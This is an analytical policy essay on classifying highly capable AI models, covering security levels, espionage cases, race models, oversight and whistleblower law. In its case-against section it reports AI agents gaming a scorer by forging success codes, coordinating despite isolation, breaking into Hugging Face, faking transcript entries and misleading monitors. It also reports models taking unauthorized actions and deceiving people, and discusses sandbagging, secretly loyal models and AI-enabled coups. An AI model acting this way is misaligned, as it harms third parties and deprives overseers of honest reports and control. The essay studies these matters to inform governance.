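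When governments share information, flaws in a private company's model can also become secret in a second country. Under the 2009 American order, unauthorized disclosure of a foreign government's information is presumed to damage national security. If British testers found a weakness in an American company's model and told the American government in confidence, American officials could classify the British report even though their government had paid for neither the model nor the test.

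Much of the cooperation on AI testing takes place outside classified channels. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced a partnership with Canada's institute in 2024. In July 2025 the British institute reported on an international exercise in testing AI agents, which covered fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. Members of an international network of such institutes have committed to share findings "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what to withhold.

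A finding is harder to share when it has several sources. Suppose the British institute used a secret tool from an intelligence agency and a classified American tip to find a flaw in an unreleased model, and wanted to warn Germany. It might need permission from the agency, the US government and the developer, whose access agreement could forbid disclosure. Any of them could delay the warning. Governments can also stop the exchange earlier, as the White House reportedly did to British testers in September 2026.

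Originator control would be particularly awkward for a model trained on several allies' secrets. An official can delete a British paragraph from an American report before sending it to Germany, but there is no reliable way to remove what a trained model has learned from British files. The United States might therefore need Britain's consent to share the model, and if ten allies had contributed data, each could have a veto.

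## The case for secrecy over highly capable AI

Some writers think the United States should go beyond the measures of 2026 and treat its most capable AI models as state secrets. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some models, or insights into how to build them, give whoever has them a large military or criminal advantage.
2. Capable states will try to steal them.
3. Companies do not protect them well enough on their own.
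4. Classification would protect them better.
5. The protection would last long enough to matter.

The argument fails if any one of these five premises is false. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. They are not independent, because a model that gives a larger advantage is also more tempting to steal. Someone who accepts all five would still have to weigh the drawbacks of secrecy.

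### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He argued that American laboratories guarded their unpublished training methods so poorly that China could easily steal them. He thought these methods would matter sooner than model weights, because a rival could use them to train its own models with far less computing power. He expected the government to take over security for the most advanced work, with cleared researchers working in secure rooms. He also argued that secrecy would help safety, because a developer with a lead of several months could spend some of that time making its system safe, which it could not do with a rival close behind.

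In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) asks for classification more directly. He is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He would leave low-risk models alone and have the state enforce secrecy over the most sensitive parts of intermediate-risk ones, such as their weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centers, cleared staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. His plan would probably need a new law, since the 2009 order does not cover most privately built models.

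Others accept most of the argument but don't call for classification. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national program to develop much stronger defenses that the government or companies could use if needed. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, Gladstone AI, a consulting firm whose findings Arnold cites, took no position on whether the government should run a "Manhattan Project" for AI. But the firm warned that weaknesses in existing data centers could doom such a project from the start.

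### What a thief would gain

Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). To run the model, a thief with the weights needs only suitable computers and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards.

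The size of the advantage depends on what the model can do that others cannot. An attack on widely used encryption is probably the clearest case. If only one state knew of such an attack, it could read other people's messages for as long as they trusted that encryption, and they would have no reason to stop using it.

There are good reasons to doubt that Senator Warner's claim that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours is literally true. The official who later spoke to the Associated Press said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, according to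 Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Joshi seems to have been inferring this rather than reporting details of the test, which the NSA has not published. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models when he made the remark, so he had a reason to put it strongly.

Even the milder account suggests that Mythos could save a skilled attacker a lot of work, but an attacker may not need Mythos in particular. In June 2026 more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, so they had reason to play down the difference. If they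 were right, a spy who failed to steal Mythos could have done much of the same work with a model that anyone could download.

The premise is therefore more convincing for a particular discovery, or for a model far ahead of all others, than for whichever model is currently the best.

### Evidence of theft and espionage

Good evidence shows that insiders try to take AI companies' know-how. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with stealing trade secrets. They alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two start-ups in China, one of which he had founded. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he allegedly pasted material into a note-taking program and turned the notes into PDFs so that Google would not notice. The files described the building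 blocks of Google's AI data centers, not model weights.

A more recent case comes from OpenAI, where staff found a recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. The FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings there. Security staff also found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

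The defendant is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, not with spying for a foreign state, and a court has yet to decide whether he is guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton nevertheless told CNBC that the incident showed how far people would go to overtake the United States in AI or stay close behind it, as Frudd reported in The Epoch Times.

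There is less public evidence of theft by states. Gladstone's researchers told TIME they had learned from officials and data center operators of one attack on a top American company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property. They named neither the company nor the attacker. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. The public record therefore probably understates the problem, though outsiders cannot check by how much. Intelligence services that already steal aircraft designs are very likely interested in AI models too.

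### How well companies protect their models

RAND's scale rates security by the strongest attackers a system can probably stop. RAND based it on interviews with more than 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The Financial Times used the scale in its December 2026 report on the leading laboratories.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
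|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, routine sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defense |
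| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of defense |

Other evidence supports the Financial Times report, relayed by Daily Sabah, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither was fully at SL3, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged in its August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence than the newspaper's two unnamed sources because a company has little reason to invent a weakness.

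Even a company that fully met SL3 would have defenses against criminals and disgruntled employees but not against a determined intelligence service. The premise that protection is weak is therefore probably true if states are the main worry. The levels are imprecise, however. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

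A company bears only part of the harm from theft or, as Nevo points out, from sabotage. If a foreign state hid a flaw in a model to exploit during a war, for example, the company's peacetime profits would not fall. A company that spends heavily on security can also fall behind competitors that don't. Isolating systems and restricting employees' access could likewise slow the development of new models, according to Rosen. The government therefore has reason to require or pay for better security, but it could do so without making anything secret.

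### Security without classification

Security means keeping people from taking or damaging something, while secrecy means keeping them from knowing about it. Many people know that the American government keeps gold at Fort Knox, but very few could steal it. By contrast, a secret model on a badly protected server stays secret only until someone finds the server.

The measures RAND lists for SL5 are mostly about security. Only one line of the benchmark refers to classified information. It calls for protection "equivalent" to that required for Top Secret compartmented intelligence, but doesn't require the government to classify the model.

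| SL5 measure, or help in reaching SL5 | Does the model have to be classified? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights on an isolated network, except the copies that serve customers | No | New equipment, and slower research |
| Supervise everyone who has access, and inspect devices | No | Guards, and staff who accept the inconvenience |
| Verify key hardware and use only extremely reliable suppliers | No | Better components, some of which may depend on protective technology the government has not shared |
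| Search for software flaws that nobody has reported | No | A very skilled security team |
| Attack exercises by the NSA and other agencies | No | Clearances for the staff who learn about secret techniques |
| Warnings based on secret intelligence | No | Clearances for the staff who receive them |

The last two rows come from Nevo's proposal. The classified information they involve is the agencies' methods and sources. For example, a cleared engineer could use a classified warning to repair a server that runs an unclassified model.

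Nobody could have built a full SL5 system when RAND published its report in 2024. The report said that developers would probably need help from the national security community. Nevo wrote a year later that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states. His plan includes a secure data center that the government would own and run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

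Secrecy over a model would do little to protect a data center from sabotage, because the attackers would not need to know anything about the model inside. Gladstone claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year, according to TIME.

Classification would mainly add legal controls. A cleared employee who leaked a training method could face prison for disclosing national defense information, as well as a lawsuit from her employer. Officials could bar the company from publishing the method and decide who needed to know it. They could also hide what a model can do, so that a foreign intelligence service would not know which company was most worth attacking. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the government may want to keep some capabilities ambiguous while it prepares a response, but also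 sees strong reasons to disclose even fairly sensitive information.

These legal powers would help more with know-how than with weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company can limit how quickly anyone copies them out of a building. An architecture or training method is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more employees need to know it for their jobs than need access to the weights. The threat of prosecution might deter an engineer from describing it to a new employer, which physical security can't prevent.

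### Secrets that cleared people gave away

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that clearances can fail to protect secrets. It had guards, censors and strict compartments, but the Soviet Union still obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on information. All three had permission to work at the laboratory. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb.

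Historians often estimate that the spies saved Soviet scientists a year or two. They could not save more time because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would have much less left to do. Strict secrecy did not prevent later losses either. RAND notes that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, including thefts of the NSA's and the CIA's own hacking tools.

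Despite these failures, classification may have prevented other thefts, which nobody can count, and ordinary commercial security might well have let more spies into Los Alamos. But the failures suggest that the largest gain would come from measures that work even when a trusted person turns out to be a spy, such as limits on copying. A company can adopt those measures even if its model is not classified. The premise that classification would protect AI better is therefore plausible, but it supports mandatory security more strongly than secrecy.

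### How long the secrets would last

A government can keep a secret and still lose its advantage because someone else makes the same discovery. This happened with public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ kept all of it secret.

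In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's. The next year three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. The British lead was about six years for the idea and four for Cocks's method. As far as the public knows, GCHQ made little use of that time. It acknowledged the work only in 1997, when the rediscovered methods were already protecting trade on the internet.

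Some discoveries stay secret much longer. In 1974 IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed a new encryption standard to resist it. IBM was a private company, and it voluntarily kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA. The secret lasted about 16 years, until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the technique around 1990.

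Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the 1970s. Far more people now work on AI, and their models can do some of the searching for flaws. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently discovered the recent weaknesses in encryption, as Caputo and colleagues reported. In its statement of 2 December, the government said it expects such capabilities to come into widespread use, including by criminals and adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Open-weight models are also close enough behind the best closed ones to shorten the time that many secrets stay useful.

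A developer with better training methods needs less computation than its rival to get the same result. Suppose improvements in methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite for their draft treaty. A developer six months ahead then needs about 58 percent of its rival's computation, and the rival can make up the difference by using about 1.7 times as many chips. If the lead is two years, the rival needs nine times as many, which even a rich state might struggle to get.

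Whether six months is long enough also depends on what the holder does with the time. A software company could repair thousands of flaws, but federal agencies, which have until 2035 to finish replacing their encryption, could replace only a small part of it. The premise that secrecy lasts long enough is strongest when defenders have a definite job they can finish quickly.

The difficulty for this argument is that classification adds the most protection to know-how, which other people can rediscover. Weights are harder to reproduce, but good security can protect them without classification.

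### What rivals know about each other

Secrecy about capabilities could also make an AI race safer, even if nobody tried to steal anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how, using a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of precaution. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

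With *n* teams, the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

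In each case *s* cannot exceed 1. Take two teams with complete enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Leader at 1.5, rival at 1.2 | Leader at 1.5, rival at 0.2 | Average over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

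The leader cuts its precautions to stay in front when it learns that its rival is close behind, and can be careful when it learns that the rival is far behind. In this example, close races raise the risk more than the other races lower it, so the average risk rises from 33 to 42 percent when the teams can see each other's capabilities.

The top row has little practical meaning because a secrecy law cannot stop a developer from learning what its own model can do. A government could at most move the teams from the bottom row to the middle one, and that can also increase the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the same formulas give an average risk of 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know both. A team that doesn't much mind losing is more willing to let a clear leader win safely, but only if it knows there is one.

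The model also supports security without secrecy, because protecting the leader's weights from theft can reduce risk even when both teams know each other's capabilities. In the first example, if better protection keeps the lead at 0.6 instead of letting it shrink to 0.3, the risk is 40 percent rather than 70 percent.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualify the result further in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model in which the weaker team sometimes wins. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Revealing capabilities can reduce the danger if rivals discover that they are too far apart to be worth racing, or increase it if they discover that they are close and should cut corners. To judge whether hiding its progress would help, a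 government would therefore need to know how close its rival was, but the rival might be hiding its progress too.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) examines a race of many rounds in which a careless developer risks losing what it has already gained. Developers who ignore safety tend to do best when the prize can be reached quickly, but careful ones can come out ahead if the race is long and the risk of an accident is high enough. Developers have less reason to cut corners in that kind of long, risky race, so hiding their capabilities from each other would probably do less to reduce the risk.

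## The case against secrecy over highly capable AI

Some critics of secrecy think the public should always know what the most capable models can do. Others would accept a secret model as long as people with no stake in it could inspect it and report what they found. Both groups argue that secrecy hides faults and shields the people in charge, that officials classify far too much, and that rivals will fear a hidden program more than a visible one. Outside reviewers with clearances could answer some of these objections but not all.

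### Faults that outsiders find

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that act on their own) tried to break into practice software. Hundreds of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

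According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs have no flaw that works as intended. Within hours the agents found a way to forge the codes that would prove success. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

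The investigators also found that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the faking they saw was small in scale, but it matters to other developers because many of them supervise agents by reading transcripts.

The public would have known about the break-in without METR, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts. It is harder to judge how much else would have come out, since OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work. If the agents had been running a classified model, Hugging Face would still have noticed the break-in, but the explanation for it could have stayed secret for years.

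Published government tests have helped in a similar way. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests in July (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so ordinary customers would probably see such behavior much less often. But other testers now know to monitor their networks more closely.

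### Cleared evaluators and embedded auditors

The best reply is that none of these discoveries required the public to have the model. METR's team read unredacted transcripts in OpenAI's offices, and a government could give researchers with clearances the same access to a classified model.

Officials and lawmakers are already moving toward inside reviewers for commercial models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies' own staff could use them. Two competing bills would rely on independent verification organizations.

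A few reviewers with good access can be more useful than many with poor access. Suppose each outsider who can only query a model has a 5 percent chance of finding a certain fault. If their chances are independent, six outsiders will find it 26 percent of the time and a hundred will find it 99 percent of the time. If full access raises each reviewer's chance to 40 percent, six will find it 95 percent of the time. Independence is the weak assumption, because six reviewers chosen by the same agency may all overlook the same fault.

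The METR investigation shows how much a review's findings can depend on what reviewers may see. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The team then substantially expanded and revised its report.

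Even then, the investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, and the questions it agreed with the team did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had wanted such investigations to trace misbehavior to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

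Inspectors with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back. But they would still depend on the agency for their clearances, and the agency could punish a reviewer who caused it trouble simply by finding that she no longer had a need to know.

### What a cleared researcher may not do

Suppose a university researcher with a clearance discovers that a classified model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. She can report this to the program's managers, who may fix the problem. But if the finding is classified, she can't publish it, even in her own words. People who sign the agreement for access to compartmented intelligence must also submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives.

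When a cleared researcher finds a behavior in a classified model, nobody outside the program can replicate her experiment, because the model and the test questions stay in a secure facility. She could look for the same behavior in a commercial model, but if she found it, she might struggle to prove that her paper did not draw on the secret work, and she might reasonably drop the subject. A colleague who had never accepted a clearance would be freer to work on it, so some of the best researchers may refuse to become cleared evaluators.

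A researcher whose finding is classified can discuss it only with people who have both a clearance and a need-to-know. If the critic most likely to spot an error in her method is a Canadian professor, she can't ask him. A leak wouldn't free her to speak, because under the 2009 executive order, classified information stays classified after an unauthorized disclosure. If a newspaper published her result, she might be unable to comment on it even though other experts could. When WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House told agencies to remind employees and contractors that leaked information remains classified.

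These limits weaken the scrutiny that science normally provides. METR had to rely heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the enormous transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled it. Readers of a public report can at least see that weakness and look for evidence against the conclusions, but the readers of a classified report may be too few, or too dependent on the program, to do so.

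Cleared and uncleared researchers can find different things, as they did with American encryption devices in the 1990s. The government wanted telephone makers to adopt the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a classified method but let officials with a warrant decrypt them. In 1993 the government let five outside cryptographers examine the method, and they reported that it was strong. The next year Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher who had not seen the method, experimented with a related device and found that users could defeat the part that let officials in. They could try random values until the device accepted one, which took less than an hour on average. The five reviewers had not necessarily made a mistake, since they had concentrated on the strength of the encryption, while Blaze studied the officials' means of access and could publish what he found.

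Good reviewers inside a classified program would greatly reduce uncorrected errors, but secrecy itself would still make a fault that nobody thought to ask about more likely to survive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* adds that a classified setting may reduce a model's risks without removing them, since a subtle failure in a military workflow can spread quickly.

### Hidden mistakes and hidden power

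Even when officials have a plausible security reason for secrecy, it can protect them from the consequences of their mistakes. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted its claim that the report involved military secrets, which the widows had no way to test. In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and revealed nothing important about the equipment. A later court refused to reopen the case, partly because officials in 1953 might honestly have feared that small details would help an enemy.

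Much more could go wrong with a highly capable AI model that only a few people control. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI removes an old protection against tyranny, the need for many people to cooperate with anyone who wants to seize power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can resign or warn the press. AI systems that replaced them might obey whoever was in charge.

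The paper describes two further dangers. Somebody could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaved normally until it had a chance to help them. A small group could also have sole use of a model that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. Secrecy makes both easier, because fewer people can inspect the model and fewer institutions have anything comparable. No government or company is known to have attempted a coup this way, so the argument rests on what future models could do. Davidson and colleagues object to a few people having secret and exclusive control, but they also want strong security, since a thief could misuse a stolen model just as badly.

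Companies could create much the same situation without classification. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, warn that a developer might use its best models internally to speed up its own research and gain enormous power before outsiders noticed. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common the behavior was. If the models had been classified, employees could have gone to prison for describing the behavior to a reporter.

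### Whether overseers would notice

Defenders of secrecy reply that Congress and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government agencies, can oversee a program without making it public. This has worked, though sometimes very slowly. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams. A Senate investigation exposed the arrangement in 1975, 30 years after it began, and Congress passed a law restricting such surveillance in 1978. A delay that long would be far too long for an AI model whose owners could gain a decisive lead within months.

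Overseers also need staff who understand the technology, and protection from being fired for reporting something unwelcome. In a waived special access program, only a few lawmakers and staff learn the details. Inspectors general can demand documents and interview witnesses, but the defense secretary can stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain secret matters, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

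The Commerce Department's AI testing center has stopped publishing its reports. The White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, and some critics fear that the center's findings could be altered or muted, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

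Members of Congress can achieve a lot by asking persistently about a program, but only if they know it exists. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked the Defense Department for a briefing within 60 days on a new committee to plan for more advanced AI. LawAI, a research institute, argues that sustained interest from even one or a few members could keep the committee's work a high priority for the department. Banks knew about the committee because Congress had ordered the department to create it.

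Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. The public can more easily get records from such an agency with tools such as the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for records about the unpublished August framework and obtained 132 pages. These revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The act exempts properly classified information, so a request about a secret model would probably produce even less.

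### What a whistleblower may lawfully do

An engineer who thinks officials are misusing a classified AI model may report it to an inspector general who is authorized to receive the information. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out the procedure for employees and contractors of intelligence agencies. If the complaint is an "urgent concern", the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the engineer can contact the committees herself, but she must first give notice and get instructions on how to do so securely.

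The definition of an urgent concern fits some complaints about AI better than others. It covers serious abuses, violations of law and failings in an intelligence activity, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An engineer's report that officials were using a model to spy on a senator would clearly qualify, but a warning that a model was too deceptive to deploy might be dismissed as a disagreement with managers about acceptable risk.

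The seven-day limit has also failed in practice. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received the complaint weeks late, after the dispute had become public.

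Other laws protect defense contractors' employees from reprisals for reporting lawbreaking or a serious danger to public safety to an inspector general or a member of Congress. These laws do not allow employees to give secrets to unauthorized people. California has protected certain safety staff at leading AI developers since January 2026, but a state law can't authorize the disclosure of federal secrets.

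An engineer who takes classified information to a journalist can be charged under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted a public interest defense. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped Defense Department investigators examine a wasteful surveillance program and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including keeping classified documents. They dropped all ten the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, misusing a government computer. By then he had lost his career at the agency. His case gives AI engineers a reason to report concerns through official channels, but also to stay silent if officials do not act.

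Better whistleblower laws could answer much of this objection. Congress could, for example, define an undisclosed loss of control over an AI model as an urgent concern and let the inspector general send complaints about it directly to the committees. That would help lawmakers learn about dangerous models, but voters would still not know about them. Anyone who believes that voters should decide whether to build such models would therefore still object to the secrecy itself.

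### How much officials overclassify

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much information officials classify unnecessarily. The best-known estimates, which come from people with wide access to secrets, vary greatly.

| Source | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board task force on secrecy | 1970 | The government could reduce classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent |
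| Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official | 2004 | About half of classification decisions may be unnecessary |
| Thomas Kean, chair of the commission on the September 11 attacks | 2004 | Three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified |
| Audit by the Information Security Oversight Office | 2006 | 24 percent of a sample did not meet the standard, and another 12 percent was questionable |

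The first three figures are impressions, and Kean's applies only to what his commission read. The audit is better evidence because auditors examined individual documents. But they sampled old records that agencies had removed from public shelves, and these may have been more or less sensitive than typical classified records. The estimates support the claim that overclassification is common, but they don't establish a particular percentage for AI.

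Officials' incentives make high estimates of unnecessary classification believable. An analyst who leaves a sensitive fact unmarked could lose her clearance, but she will probably face no consequences for marking a harmless one Secret. The people harmed by unnecessary secrecy are mostly strangers to her, such as a hospital engineer who never gets a useful warning. Copying the markings from an old document is also quicker than deciding which sentences still need them.

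AI could strengthen these incentives because an official may not know which facts about a model are dangerous. If she were asked about a graph of how a model's score rises with more training, she might classify it as a precaution, even though several companies have published similar graphs. Researchers without clearances would then spend time and money rediscovering the result.

Better classification guides are the usual remedy, but officials seem able to create far fewer new secrets and still classify just as many documents. In its first years the 2009 order required agencies to review their guides, and the number of new original decisions fell from about 225,000 in fiscal year 2010 to about 47,000 in 2014. By the oversight office's count, derivative decisions rose from about 77 million in 2010 to about 95 million in 2012, then fell back to about 77 million in 2014. Agencies partly estimated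 these numbers.

Penalties have had even less effect. The documents in the Drake case included an email that the NSA had classified. J. William Leonard, a former director of the oversight office, thought it contained nothing secret and filed a complaint asking for sanctions against those responsible. His successor's office rejected the complaint in 2012. If a former head of the oversight office could not get anyone punished, an ordinary employee has little reason to try.

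Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro of the Brennan Center, a law institute, proposed a more practical system in 2011. Officials would briefly explain their classification decisions, and inspectors general would conduct random audits. Employees who in good faith failed to mark information as classified would not be punished, and those who successfully challenged a classification decision could earn small cash rewards. This seems more promising than another warning in annual training because it would change the consequences employees face.

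Overclassification is therefore a good argument for limiting and auditing an AI secrecy program, but a weak argument for having no secrets at all. Even the task force that wanted to cut technical secrets by 90 percent would have kept some.

### What rivals may imagine

A government that can't see a rival's program has to guess, and cautious military planners tend to assume the worst. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961, analysts used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then, the supposed missile gap had helped justify a large American buildup.

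*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, considers how the United States could prevent similar fears about AI. A foreign government might expect AI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way everywhere indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a government that expected the United States to use one to destroy it might start a war first. They propose a policy of restraint, in which the United States decides not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI makes that easy, and persuades those countries that the decision will last.

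Persuading them is difficult because a promise is believable only if whoever made it would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Damage to a country's reputation may seem trivial to a government that is about to dominate the world. Visible sacrifices made in advance don't help much either, since an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to make a reassuring gesture. A new president may also want different things from the one who made the promise.

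Restraint is more practical if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would use it. Then the United States only has to reduce their fear enough that war seems worse to them than waiting. Patell and Guest suggest combining several partial measures, such as training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a foreign country, which could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

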